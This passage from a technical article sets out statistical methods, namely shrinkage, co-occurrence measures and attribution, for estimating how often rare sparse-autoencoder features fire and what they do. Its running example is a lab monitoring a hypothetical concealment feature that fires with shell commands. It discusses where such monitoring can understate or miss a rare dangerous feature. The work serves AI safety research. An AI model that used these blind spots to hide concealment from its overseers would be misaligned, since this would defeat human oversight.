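The first term contains the feature's own observed rate and the second the group average. The prior carries as much weight as $\beta$ tokens of data, so it dominates when $\beta$ is much larger than $N$. (The beta-binomial model, which uses a beta prior and counts firings out of $N$ tokens, gives practically the same answer when rates are small.)

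To fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$, one calculates how likely each count is when the feature's rate is unknown. Averaging the Poisson probability over the gamma prior gives the negative binomial distribution:

$$P(n)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+n)}{\Gamma(\alpha)\,n!}\left(\frac{\beta}{\beta+N}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{N}{\beta+N}\right)^{n}$$

($\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions.) We then numerically find the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that maximize the product of these probabilities over all features, including those that never fired.

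For example, the best fit to the car insurance data from the last section, with one year as the unit of exposure, is $\alpha\approx0.70$ and $\beta\approx3.27$, so the estimate for someone with $n$ claims is $(0.70+n)/4.27$.

| Claims this year | Policyholders | Number the model expects | Good-Turing estimate for next year | Gamma-Poisson estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,840 | 7,849 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
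| 1 | 1,317 | 1,287 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 239 | 256 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 42 | 54 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| 5 or more | 9 | 3.3 | 3.4 (average) | 1.5 (average) |

The gamma-Poisson estimates rise smoothly and agree with Good-Turing where there are many people, but they are much lower in the last row. The Good-Turing figure in that row is very uncertain because it comes from the claims of five people. But the model also predicts only about three people with five or more claims, and there are nine. The population seems to include a few drivers with far more accidents than a single gamma allows for, and the model shrinks their estimates too far.

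### Why the total error falls

In 1956 Herbert Robbins found a formula for the posterior mean that works whatever the prior is. Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025), in *Besting Good–Turing*, write it as

$$(n+1)\,\frac{f(n+1)}{f(n)},$$

where $f(n)$ is the probability that a feature has a count of $n$. If one replaces $f$ by the observed shares of features, this becomes the Good-Turing corrected count. Good-Turing is therefore an empirical Bayes method that never writes down a prior.

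The formula improves accuracy because an estimator based only on the counts must assign all 50,000 singletons the same value. The average of their true expected counts, about 0.8, minimizes the total squared error. The gain is largest when features have similar expected counts. If a million features all have an expected count of one, the raw counts have a total squared error of about a million, and replacing each count with the group average removes nearly all of it. But the average is a poor fit for some singletons. A feature with an expected count of five has a 3% chance of firing exactly once, and for that feature 0.8 is a worse estimate than one.

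The most famous result of this kind is a shrinkage formula that James and Stein published in 1961 for three or more independent, normally distributed measurements with equal variances. They proved that its expected total squared error is lower than that of the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, describes shrinkage as a deliberate bias that improves the performance of the estimates as a group. He adds that attempts to extend the theorem to Poisson counts gave encouraging results for large samples but not the same exact guarantee.

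In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) tested shrinkage on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 at-bats to predict his average for the rest of the season. Shrinkage cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and gave a better prediction for 15 of the 18. One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom they had included because he was known to be exceptional. He hit .400 in his first 45 at-bats and .346 over the rest of the season, but shrinkage gave a prediction of .290. In theory, the expected squared error for a single player can be 4.6 times that of his raw average, even though the expected total is always lower.

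### What this means for a dangerous feature

The objection for AI safety is that nearly all rare features are harmless. A dangerous feature that fires more often than its neighbors will get an estimate closer to theirs, and the method accepts this error because it improves the estimates for everything else. (A silent feature moves the other way, from zero up toward the group average.)

Suppose a lab fits a gamma prior to the number of documents in which each rare feature fires, and finds $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=100{,}000$ documents. The prior's mean rate is then one document in 200,000. Feature A fired in 4 of 100,000 documents, so its estimate is $4.5/200{,}000$, or 2.25 documents in 100,000, a little over half the observed rate. If the prior had the same mean but a $\beta$ of a million documents, the estimate would be 0.8 in 100,000, about a fifth of the observed rate. The larger $\beta$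 is relative to the sample size, the more strongly the prior pulls estimates toward its mean.

Drug regulators have long used shrinkage for a similar purpose. In *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), DuMouchel designed a gamma-Poisson method for tables of drugs and side effects with millions of cells, most of which contain a 0 or a 1. *Pharmacovigilance study of GLP-1 receptor agonists for metabolic and nutritional adverse events* notes that shrinkage methods tend to flag fewer drug–side effect pairs than unshrunk ratios, and *Gender and age variations in neuropsychiatric adverse events of cetirizine and levocetirizine* mentions that they may delay detection of a real problem. Flagging fewer pairs isn't necessarily worse, since small samples produce many false alarms, but a delay is harder to accept if a single missed event could be catastrophic.

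Whether the objection applies to feature A depends on why the lab is looking at it. If the lab picked A out of a million features for its high count, chance probably inflated that count, and shrinkage is the right correction. If the lab noticed A because it fired during an actual cover-up, the other million features are a poor comparison group.

### Protecting the exceptions

A lab can fit separate priors to groups of similar features, so that feature A's estimate moves toward those of other safety-relevant features rather than those of features for Rwanda or Amelia Earhart. For their Good-Turing estimates, Gale and Church grouped word pairs by how often they should occur by chance. This gave about 1,400 different estimates for pairs they had never seen.

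Grouping can make a rare danger easier to detect. DuMouchel (2012), in *Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Study Safety Issues*, analyzed ten related kidney and dehydration problems in pooled drug trials. Anuria, in which the body stops producing urine, affected eight patients on the drug and none in the comparison group, but a separate analysis of anuria found no significant effect. All ten problems were more common with the drug. Shrinking the estimate for anuria toward their typical effect lowered it but reduced its uncertainty even more, so the effect became significant.

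This only works if the members of the group are plausibly alike. Most features that a lab flags as relevant to concealment fire mainly on fiction and news, so a feature for actual concealment could be an exception within that group too. A group of 200 features also provides little data for estimating its own prior, and borrowing a prior from elsewhere is risky. Han and colleagues fitted one to the word counts in *Hamlet*, and it beat Good-Turing on samples from 32 of 38 other Shakespeare plays but did not work well on *The Lord of the Rings*. A prior from pretraining text may similarly fail on agent transcripts.

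A lab can also use a prior that allows for extreme rates instead of dividing the features. This is worth doing even without the safety objection, because a single gamma prior can also increase total error. Datta and Dunson (2016), in *Bayesian inference on quasi-sparse count data*, simulated sets of 200 or 500 counts in which 80% to 90% had a true mean of zero and a few had large means. A single gamma prior had a larger average error than the raw counts in four of six settings. A nonparametric prior, which lets the data determine the shape of the distribution, had a smaller error than the raw counts in all six. Han and colleagues found that a prior of this kind usually outperforms Good-Turing too, and it always gives a higher estimate to a feature with a higher count. However, it needs a minimum value for silent features, because it can otherwise make their rates unrealistically small.

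Flexible priors protect clear exceptions much better than borderline ones. Suppose 99% of features follow the gamma prior above, and the other 1% follow a much wider one that averages ten documents in 100,000 ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=10{,}000$). The estimates, in documents per 100,000, are then:

| Documents observed | Single gamma | Mixture of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 19.1 |

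A feature that fired in 20 documents almost certainly belongs to the wider group, so its estimate stays close to the observed rate. Feature A has only a 5% chance of belonging there, so its estimate hardly changes. Datta and Dunson designed their prior to shrink small counts strongly and leave large ones alone, since small counts may be measurement errors. But a dangerous feature may also have fired only a few times so far. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2025) warn in *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance* that the fitted values of a mixture of two gammas can depend heavily on where the search starts.

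A direct way to limit the damage is to cap how far shrinkage can move an estimate. Efron and Morris allowed each player's estimate to move by at most 0.68 standard deviations. This reduced the largest possible expected error for one player from 4.6 times that of the raw average to 1.52 times, while keeping 80% of the expected benefit. Clemente's prediction became .351, close to his true .346. But the cap worsened the prediction for Thurman Munson, which was already the worst in the data, because it limited how far his estimate could rise from his initial .178 toward his final .316.

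For feature A, a count of four documents has a standard error of about two, so the same cap would stop the estimate at 2.6 documents in 100,000 instead of 2.25. A lab that worries mainly about underestimates could cap only the downward adjustments. Its estimates would then be too high on average, which may be acceptable when deciding how many alarms to prepare for.

A lab can also report an upper limit from the posterior distribution. According to *Two decades of prescription opioid-related cardiovascular safety signals*, drug-safety analysts mainly use the lower limit of the shrunken estimate, which guards against false alarms. A lab that wants to avoid missing a danger should look at the upper limit instead.

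But the upper limit depends on the same prior as the estimate. For feature A, in documents per 100,000, the upper ends of the 95% intervals are:

| Method | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Single gamma prior | 4.8 |
| Mixture of two gammas | 5.4 |
| Half-count (Jeffreys) prior | 9.5 |
| Exact Poisson interval | 10.2 |

With either fitted prior, the limit is about half the exact one. It allows for uncertainty about where A lies among the other features, but not for the possibility that A doesn't belong with them. An upper quantile therefore answers the objection well only if the prior gives little weight to the other features. The half-count prior overestimated the silent total tenfold, but it works well here because it hardly changes the result for a single feature that has fired a few times.

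### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the lab wants to know:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| How often will a group of silent features fire in total? | Good-Turing |
| What are the rates of many features, with the smallest total error? | Empirical Bayes with a flexible prior |
| Which features have the highest rates? | Raw counts if the samples are equal, otherwise empirical Bayes |
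| How high could the rate of one dangerous feature be? | Raw document count with an exact upper limit |
| What is a nonzero rate for one feature, for use in a formula? | Add a half, but never sum the results |

If a group of features is chosen in advance and all of them have already fired, the sum of their raw counts is enough, because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel.

Shrinkage doesn't change a ranking if all features come from the same sample and share one prior, because a higher count always gives a higher estimate. It can change the ranking when some features have more data than others. Efron and Morris estimated infection rates for the parasitic disease toxoplasmosis in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the lowest raw rate was 66.5% below expectation, but its data were so poor that the estimate shrank to 14% below. A city with better data moved only from 29.6% to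 22.5% below, which gave it the lowest estimated rate. A lab would see similar changes if it had measured some features on far more text than others, or if some features fired in much longer bursts.

When a lab computes exact upper limits for many features, some may be too low. Each limit has up to a 2.5% chance of being too low, so among 200 flagged features, up to five on average could have true rates above their limits. If the lab needs all 200 limits to hold at once, it has to use a higher confidence level for each.

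DuMouchel recommends running an analysis with minimal shrinkage alongside the main one to show how much the prior changes the estimates. For feature A, that means reporting the observed 4 documents in 100,000, the shrunken estimate of 2.25, the exact upper limit of 10.2, and the group of features used to set the prior.

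## Estimating how often two features fire together

In the worked example, feature A (hiding actions) fired on 20 tokens, and feature B (shell commands) also fired on 2 of them, 200 times the 0.01 expected under independence. This could mean that hiding actions and running commands are related in the model. It could also be a coincidence, because a search through billions of pairs always turns up some overlaps like this.

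### How few joint firings a pair has

A dictionary of a million features has about 500 billion pairs. If 300 features are active on each token, a sample of 100 million tokens contains about 4.5 trillion joint firings, an average of nine per pair. But common features account for most of these firings, so the typical pair has far fewer than nine.

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give figures for real dictionaries. They trained one SAE on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, with a penalty that makes each output feature depend on only a few input features. Then they ran 10,000 web documents through three small models. For each pair of input and output features, they counted the tokens on which the derivative of the output feature with respect to the input feature was nonzero. The derivative can be nonzero only when both features fire.

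| Model | Features in each dictionary | Median count per pair | Mean count per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 32,768 | 3 | 179 |
| Pythia-160m | 49,152 | 2 | 63 |
| Pythia-410m | 65,536 | 6 | 119 |

These figures cover only pairs that fired together at least once, and half of those did so six times or fewer. Most pairs never fired together. Each dictionary has 32 features active per token, which gives 1,024 joint firings per token. If the documents average 500 tokens, the Pythia-70m sample contains about 5 billion joint firings. At an average of 179 per pair, they come from roughly 29 million different pairs. That is under 3% of the roughly one billion possible pairs, so the median count over all pairs is zero.

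The features in these dictionaries also fire much more often than A. The average one in Pythia-70m fires about once every 1,000 tokens, while A fires once every 5 million.

### What the usual measures do to a rare pair

Suppose A fires on $n_A$ of $N$ tokens, B on $n_B$, and both on $n_{AB}$. The expected joint count under independence is $E=n_An_B/N$. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the observed-to-expected ratio, and its normalized version (NPMI) divides by the largest value PMI could take for that joint count:

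$$\mathrm{PMI}=\log_2\frac{n_{AB}}{E}\qquad \mathrm{NPMI}=\frac{\mathrm{PMI}}{\log_2(N/n_{AB})}$$

NPMI is 1 if the two features always fire together and 0 if they are independent. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, and Jaccard similarity is the share of tokens with either feature that have both:

$$\phi=\frac{n_{AB}N-n_An_B}{\sqrt{n_A(N-n_A)\,n_B(N-n_B)}}\qquad J=\frac{n_{AB}}{n_A+n_B-n_{AB}}$$

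The overlap coefficient divides the joint count by the count of the rarer feature. If A is rarer than B, the coefficient is the share of A's firings on which B also fires.

The table shows all of these for A and B and for three comparison cases. In the second column, A never fires without B. In the third, two common features fire 50,000 times each and 5,000 times together. In the last, two rare features fire 20 times each and fire together on one token, which could easily be a coincidence.

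| Measure | A and B | A only with B | Two common features | Two rare features, one shared token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 200 | 2,000 | 200 | 250,000 |
| PMI (bits) | 7.6 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 17.9 |
| NPMI | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Phi | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Jaccard | 0.00004 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Overlap | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

PMI ranks pairs in the same order as the plain ratio, so it too puts the pair with a single shared token first. It also can't distinguish A and B, which fire together twice, from the common features, which fire together 5,000 times.

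Phi and Jaccard have the opposite problem when one feature is rare and the other is common. B fires 2,500 times as often as A, so most of B's firings must occur without A. This limits phi to about $\sqrt{n_A/n_B}=0.02$ and Jaccard to about $n_A/n_B=0.0004$, even if A never fires without B. A ranking by either measure would put A and B near the bottom, however strongly they are connected. Two rare features don't have this limit, and a single shared token gives them a phi of 0.05, which is above the maximum for A and B.

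NPMI lies between these extremes, but a fixed cutoff still works poorly. A cutoff of 0.6 would keep the coincidental pair and reject A and B, even if A fired only when B did.

The overlap coefficient is the easiest to interpret, since a value of 0.1 means that B fires on 10% of A's tokens. But it doesn't correct for overlap that occurs by chance. If B fired on half of all tokens, its overlap with any unrelated feature would be about 0.5.

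### What studies of features have used

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared five measures of co-occurrence on a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted two features as co-occurring if both activated above 1 in the same 256-token block. For each measure, they grouped features that tended to co-occur and checked whether features in the same group also had similar directions. Every measure produced a group for math and code. The groups based on the phi coefficient matched the directions best, far more closely than chance would explain.

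This is a good reason to use phi for mapping the overall structure of a dictionary, but we can learn little from it about a feature with 20 firings. The study used at most four blocks per document, or 200,000 in total. A feature that appears in one block in a million would have an 82% chance of not appearing in any of them.

Levinson also used phi, averaging its absolute value over about 209 million pairs. His method, which penalizes features whose directions are easy to rebuild from a small second dictionary, lowered the average by 7.5%. He chose phi because it adjusts for firing rates, so a change in those rates alone should not change the result. That holds for independent features, but the highest value phi can reach still depends on the two rates, as A and B show.

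One of Levinson's examples shows the effect. A dictionary trained without the penalty had a feature for "flash" meaning something sudden and brief. The dictionary trained with the penalty had a separate feature for Adobe Flash, which got the best interpretability score in his analysis of Gemma 2 9B. The phi between the two features was only 0.173, which he attributes to the rarity of the software sense. If the Adobe feature fired only when the general one did, a phi of 0.173 would mean that it fired about 3% as often.

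Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used NPMI to look for unexpected associations in collections of documents. They counted two features as co-occurring if both fired anywhere in a document, and searched for pairs with high NPMI but dissimilar descriptions. They also considered using the larger of the two conditional probabilities, but it doesn't correct for how common each feature is, and it gave high values to more pairs, which made it harder to choose a cutoff.

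To test the method, they added texts with a known association, such as Croatian text full of emojis, to a collection of 10,000. They could recover the associations when the added texts made up between 0.1% and 1% of the collection, so as few as ten documents were enough. A language model given the collection in ten batches was less reliable. When 0.2% of the texts were added ones, it didn't detect the association between Croatian and emojis in any batch. The method requires a dictionary with the right features. With a smaller dictionary of 16,000 features, they recovered none of the associations, probably because it often had no feature for the concepts involved.

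In a case study of how OpenAI's models changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, Jiang and colleagues kept only pairs with an NPMI above 0.5 whose features fired in more than 1% of documents. This left about 70 pairs, few enough for a person to read. Feature A fires in 0.004% of documents, so it would have to fire in 250 times as many to reach the 1% cutoff. Neither Li and colleagues nor Levinson describes a minimum firing rate, but their samples and dictionaries were small enough to leave out most features as rare as A.

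### The gamma-Poisson shrinker

DuMouchel's method for tables of drugs and side effects, mentioned in the last section, is called the gamma-Poisson shrinker. It applies shrinkage to observed-to-expected ratios. Canida and Ihrie (2017), in *openEBGM*, describe software for it that they wrote at the US Food and Drug Administration. Applied to features, it would work like this:

1. For each pair, count the joint firings $n$ and calculate the expected count $E$.
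2. Assume that $n$ is Poisson with mean $\lambda E$, where $\lambda$ is the pair's true ratio.
3. Assume that the true ratios of all pairs follow a mixture of two gamma distributions, with a share $P$ of pairs in the first. Find the five numbers $\alpha_1,\beta_1,\alpha_2,\beta_2,P$ that make the observed counts most probable.
4. For each pair, replace each $\alpha$ by $\alpha+n$ and each $\beta$ by $\beta+E$, and replace $P$ by the probability that this pair belongs to the first group:

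$$Q=\frac{P f_1(n)}{P f_1(n)+(1-P)f_2(n)}$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the negative binomial probabilities from the last section, with $E$ in place of $N$.

5. Report the geometric mean of the resulting distribution of $\lambda$ as the score and its 5th percentile as the lower bound. Analysts commonly flag a pair if the lower bound is above 2.

Canida and Ihrie fitted the model to reports about dietary supplements. About 93% of pairs fell in a group with an average ratio of 1.1, and the other 7% in a group with an average of 8. One report linked a vitamin product to a cardiac function test. The expected number under independence was 0.0003, so the plain ratio was 3,356. The shrinker gave a score of 2.63 with a lower bound of 0.52, so the pair fell far short of the usual threshold.

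A simpler method needs no fitting. It adds a half to both counts:

$$\frac{n+0.5}{E+0.5}$$

This equals the average of $\lambda$ under a single gamma prior with $\alpha=\beta=0.5$. The next table compares the methods, using the prior from the supplement data purely for illustration.

| Pair | Observed | Expected | Plain ratio | Half-count ratio | Shrinker score | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
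| A and B | 2 | 0.01 | 200 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| A more common pair | 200 | 1 | 200 | 134 | 145 | 129 |
| Two rare features | 1 | 0.000004 | 250,000 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

Both methods separate the two pairs with a plain ratio of 200, and both rank the coincidence last. They can do this because an expected count far below a half has little effect on the score, so a tiny one can't produce a huge score. For example, two joint firings give a half-count ratio of about 5 whether the expected count is 0.01 or 0.0001.

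The shrinker's score depends heavily on the prior, and a prior from drug reports is probably wrong for features. Many specific concepts occur only with a general one, as golden retrievers do with dogs. The true ratio for such a pair is one divided by the general feature's rate. For a feature that fires only with B, this ratio is 2,000, which is practically impossible under the supplement prior. Suppose instead that one pair in a thousand comes from a group with an average ratio of 200 ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.005$) and the rest from a group with an average of 1 ($\alpha=\beta=2$). The score for A and B then rises from 7.5 to 37, but the lower bound only falls from 1.2 to 1.0. The lower bound is therefore safer to report when there are so few joint firings.

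The fit also changes if it includes pairs that never appeared together. In the supplement data, including them increased computing time from under 3 seconds to over 5 minutes, and the resulting prior would give A and B a score of 4.5. With hundreds of billions of pairs, a lab would have to leave these pairs out and adjust the likelihood accordingly, which the software can do. The software can also merge pairs with the same count and similar expected counts. Canida and Ihrie recommend reducing the data to fewer than 20,000 points this way.

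### How well this works for rare events

Canida and Ihrie cite a 2006 comparison in which a simple unshrunk ratio produced more false positives than DuMouchel's method, but also more true positives.

Recent work suggests that many true positives are lost when events are rare. In *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection*, Huang and Chakraborty (2026) used simulations to compare several established methods, including the gamma-Poisson shrinker, after adjusting them to control the false discovery rate (the share of flagged drug and side effect pairs that are false). The established methods missed many real associations when the data contained many weak ones among rare side effects and new drugs.

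Their own method often found at least twice as many in that setting, because it shares information between similar drugs. For each drug and side effect, it uses either a ratio specific to that drug or a ratio shared by the group, and the data determine how often it uses each. When the data contained only a few strong associations among common side effects, the method did about as well as the older methods or somewhat better.

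Drug safety cases show that sharing can help but can also mislead. The cholesterol drug cerivastatin left the US market within four years of its introduction because it raised the risk of fatal muscle damage. People already knew that related drugs could cause the same damage, which helped them detect the risk early. But after the painkiller rofecoxib was found to raise the risk of heart disease, people suspected the related drug celecoxib of doing the same. A trial with about 24,000 patients eventually found that celecoxib's heart risk was comparable to that of ibuprofen and naproxen.

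Similarly, one could share ratios among several features for concealment in a dictionary. If three of them often fire with shell commands, a single joint firing of a fourth would be stronger evidence that it does too. This seems promising where a dictionary has split one concept into many rare features, but it would also spread a false association from one feature to related ones.

All of this evidence comes from drug reports, and applying it to features is an analogy. The closest precedent is DuMouchel's proposal to also use his method to find word pairs that appear together more often than expected. Features are easier in one respect, because a lab knows every token in its sample, including those on which neither feature fired. Drug databases contain only people who reported a problem, so analysts have to estimate expected counts without knowing how many people took each drug.

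### Searching through many pairs

If A and B are independent, the probability of two or more joint firings is

$$1-e^{-0.01}(1+0.01)\approx0.00005.$$

If the lab had chosen the pair in advance, a count of two would be strong evidence of a connection, because the exact Poisson interval for the ratio runs from 24 to 722. The shrinker's lower bound is close to 1 because the shrinker treats A and B as a pair drawn at random from the whole table.

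That treatment is appropriate if the lab found A and B by searching. If a dictionary has a million features as rare as A and the lab compares each with B, about 50 will fire together with B two or more times by chance. To keep the expected number of false alarms below 0.05, the lab would need to require at least four joint firings. If it searched all 500 billion pairs and each had an expected count of 0.01, it would need to require at least six.

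Such strict requirements rule out most rare pairs, so it is often better to estimate how many flagged pairs are false. If 500 of the million features share at least two tokens with B, about 50 of them, or 10%, are probably coincidences. If only 60 do, most of them are probably coincidences. The lab can calculate the expected number of coincidences by adding up the probability of a coincidence for every pair, and the total is correct even if the pairs aren't independent. Huang and Chakraborty point out that the usual threshold of 2 for the shrinker's lower bound doesn't guarantee any particular false discovery rate, so a lab should choose its threshold from the data.

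### Two tokens in one document

These calculations treat the two joint tokens as independent, which they aren't if both are in the same document. The expected number of documents in which A and B fire on the same token is at most 0.01, so the probability of finding at least one is up to 1%, or 200 times the figure above.

The drug-safety software avoids the equivalent mistake by giving each report an identifier and counting the report once, even if it lists the same combination several times. A lab can do the same with document identifiers.

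The size of the window also matters. Suppose B's 50,000 firings are in 10,000 of the 100,000 documents, each feature's firings in a document fall in one block of 256 tokens, and A and B share one block. The observed-to-expected ratio for A and B is then:

| Window | Observed | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 2 | 0.01 | 200 |
| Block of 256 tokens | 1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Document | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

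The document ratio measures whether the features appear in the same kind of text, and the token ratio measures whether they also fire on the same token. Ratios from studies that used different windows are therefore not comparable.

### Two features with a topic in common

Features can also fire together because both belong to the same kind of text. Jiang and colleagues found that features for questions and answers co-occur with features for software in the Pile, a large collection of training text. They read the passages and found discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site that is one of the Pile's main sources. This co-occurrence reflects what the Pile contains and gives little evidence of how the model uses those features.

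Drug-safety analysts deal with this by stratification. They divide the reports into groups, calculate an expected count in each, and add them up:

$$E=\sum_s\frac{n_{A,s}\,n_{B,s}}{N_s}$$

In the supplement data, dividing the reports by sex reduced the ratio for the cardiac function test from 3,356 to 2,120. The same division increased the ratio from 28 to 35 for another product, which had a single report of a raised heart rate.

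The correction can be much larger for features. Suppose 10% of the sample is coding text, which contains all of B's firings and 15 of A's. The expected count is then $15\times50{,}000/10{,}000{,}000=0.075$, and the ratio falls from 200 to 27. If we still treat the tokens as independent, the probability of two or more tokens where both features fire rises from 0.00005 to 0.0027.

The lab could go further and treat each document as its own group. If the document with the joint firings has 1,000 tokens, with 5 firings of A and 100 of B, chance would produce an average of 0.5 joint tokens there, so two would be unremarkable. But this comparison leaves out any tendency of A and B to appear in the same documents, which may be what the lab wants to know. Broad groups, such as conversation, coding work and fiction, are a reasonable compromise. With many narrow groups, most would contain no firings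 of A.

A lab needs only the joint rate, not an expected count, to estimate how often a monitor on the pair would raise an alarm. That rate is one document in 100,000, with an exact 95% interval from 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000.

### Testing the pair on new text

The simplest protection against chance findings is to search for pairs in one sample and test them in another. Once the lab has picked out A and B, it can run the dictionary on another 100 million tokens and treat the two features as a pair chosen in advance. If they were independent, the probability of finding even one document in which both fire on the same token would be at most 1%, or about 7% after allowing for coding text as above. If the true joint rate is one such document per 100 million tokens, the lab has a 63% chance of finding at least one. That would be decent evidence of a connection, but the question would remain open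 if the lab found none.

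## Estimating what a rare feature does to the model's output

Even if new text confirms that features A and B fire together more often than chance would explain, the lab still doesn't know whether A affects the model's output. To find out, the lab has to change A and see how the output changes, but a rare feature fires in few places where the lab can do this.

### Ablation, attribution and steering

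Ablation sets a feature to zero on a token where it fires, then runs the rest of the model again. Let $x$ be the model's activations on that token, $f$ the feature's strength, $d$ its direction, and $m$ the output of interest. The output might be the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens (a logit is the score that the model converts into a probability). The effect is then

$$m(x)-m(x-f\,d).$$

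Attribution estimates this difference without rerunning the model. It uses the gradient $\nabla m$, which describes how fast the output changes as the activations change, and assumes that the output keeps changing at that rate all the way down to zero:

$$f\,d\cdot\nabla m(x).$$

Steering sets the feature to any chosen value, and it also works on text where the feature doesn't fire.

| Method | Cost | Needs natural firings? |
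|---|---|---|
| Ablation | One forward pass for each feature on each token | Yes |
| Attribution | One backward pass per text and output, for all features | Yes |
| Steering | One forward pass for each feature, text and strength | No |

Templeton and colleagues compared attribution with ablation on two prompts, one of them the question about Kobe Bryant. Attribution had a correlation of about 0.8 with ablation effect, while a feature's strength had a correlation of only 0.12 with it. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects. The ranking depended on which wrong answer they compared "Sacramento" with. With some wrong answers, features for trivia questions or for places in general ranked highest.

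Two prompts are weak evidence that the 0.8 figure holds in general, but the lab hardly needs attribution for a feature as rare as A. Feature A fired on 20 tokens, so measuring its effect exactly takes 20 forward passes with the feature ablated, plus four ordinary passes, one per document. The lab does need attribution to search across features, because ablating each of the 300 active features on each of 100 million tokens would take 30 billion forward passes.

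### Where attribution goes wrong

Attribution errors can be much larger than a correlation of 0.8 suggests. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared attribution with exact interventions on connections between a model's components. The attribution estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were about twice as large.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature. If an intervention changes the activations by $\delta$, the exact effect is

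$$\nabla m\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\text{a smaller remainder},$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output. Attribution keeps only the first term. The second costs about three times as much as a single backward pass, and its size relative to the first indicates how far to trust the attribution. If the two are about equal, the error may be as large as the estimate. Most of the curvature comes from later layers, so looking only at the component under study doesn't help. When Zhang and Wang tried to correct attributions using the component's own curvature, the errors exceeded 750%. They tested the method on ordinary model components. For dictionary features, the firing threshold adds another source of curvature, which they didn't measure.

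The errors in attribution patching also seem to be concentrated in a few components and to repeat across prompts. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error, and the errors on one set of prompts strongly predicted those on another. A lab can therefore correct much of the error by measuring a few components exactly, if they are active often enough to measure.

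In a search for dangerous features, the most serious errors are false negatives, which are features with a large effect but a small attribution. *AtP* (2024) describes two causes. One is saturated attention, where a small change makes almost no difference although a large one would. The other is cancellation between large positive and negative effects. The paper also gives a way to put a statistical bound on the size of the effects a search has missed, which is to set aside everything with a high attribution and intervene on random subsets of the rest.

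Even an exact ablation can understate what a feature does if similar features have the same effect. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original strength before the model's predictions changed noticeably. They usually intervened on groups of related features because a single feature often contributed only part of the effect. If a dictionary has split concealment into eleven rare features, removing one may change the output little even when removing all eleven would change it substantially.

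### The effect of a firing and the effect on an average token

A feature can have a large effect whenever it fires and almost none on the average token, because

$$\text{average effect per token}=\text{firing rate}\times\text{average effect per firing}.$$

Suppose removing feature A when it fires lowers the log-probability of the model's next token by 0.30 nats (natural-log units) on average, while removing feature B when it fires lowers it by only 0.001 nats. A drop of 0.30 nats makes the token about 26% less likely.

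| | Firing rate | Effect per firing | Effect per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 in 5 million | 0.30 nats | 0.00000006 nats |
| Feature B | 1 in 2,000 | 0.001 nats | 0.0000005 nats |

Feature A has 300 times the effect of feature B per firing, but B has eight times the effect of A averaged over all tokens. The average is the right measure for finding which features the model's overall performance depends on. The effect per firing matters more for a behavior that does serious harm on a single occasion, and the lab should report the firing rate separately.

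Multiplying the firing rate by the effect per firing also combines their errors. Feature A's firing rate is estimated from four documents, so its standard error is about 50%. If the effect per firing has a standard error of 33%, the standard error of the effect per token is about 60%.

### Weighting connections by how often they act

A feature can also affect the output through other features. The virtual weight $V_{ij}$ from a source feature $i$ to a target feature $j$ can be large even if the two never fire together (see the section on Good-Turing). Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its strongest connections led to features with no clear relation to games.

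They therefore multiply each virtual weight by a statistic from data. With $a_i$ and $a_j$ for the strengths of the two features, expected residual attribution (ERA) is

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}.$$

This is the average amount that the source contributes to the target through the direct connection, counting only tokens on which the target fires. Since weak activations are often hard to interpret, they also define a target-weighted version (TWERA), which gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strong:

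$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

When they sorted the connections of the game feature by TWERA, many more of them made sense.

Both scores are exactly zero when two features never fire on the same token in the sample, however large their virtual weight. This is a problem for rare features because most pairs that include one never fire together in the sample.

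When there are a few joint firings, TWERA depends heavily on which of the two features is the source. Suppose feature A has a strength of 2 whenever it fires, B has a strength of 3, and they fire together on two tokens, as in the running example. The scores multiply the virtual weight by these factors:

| | A is the target | A is the source |
|---|---|---|
| ERA | 0.00000006 | 0.00000004 |
| TWERA | 0.3 | 0.00008 |

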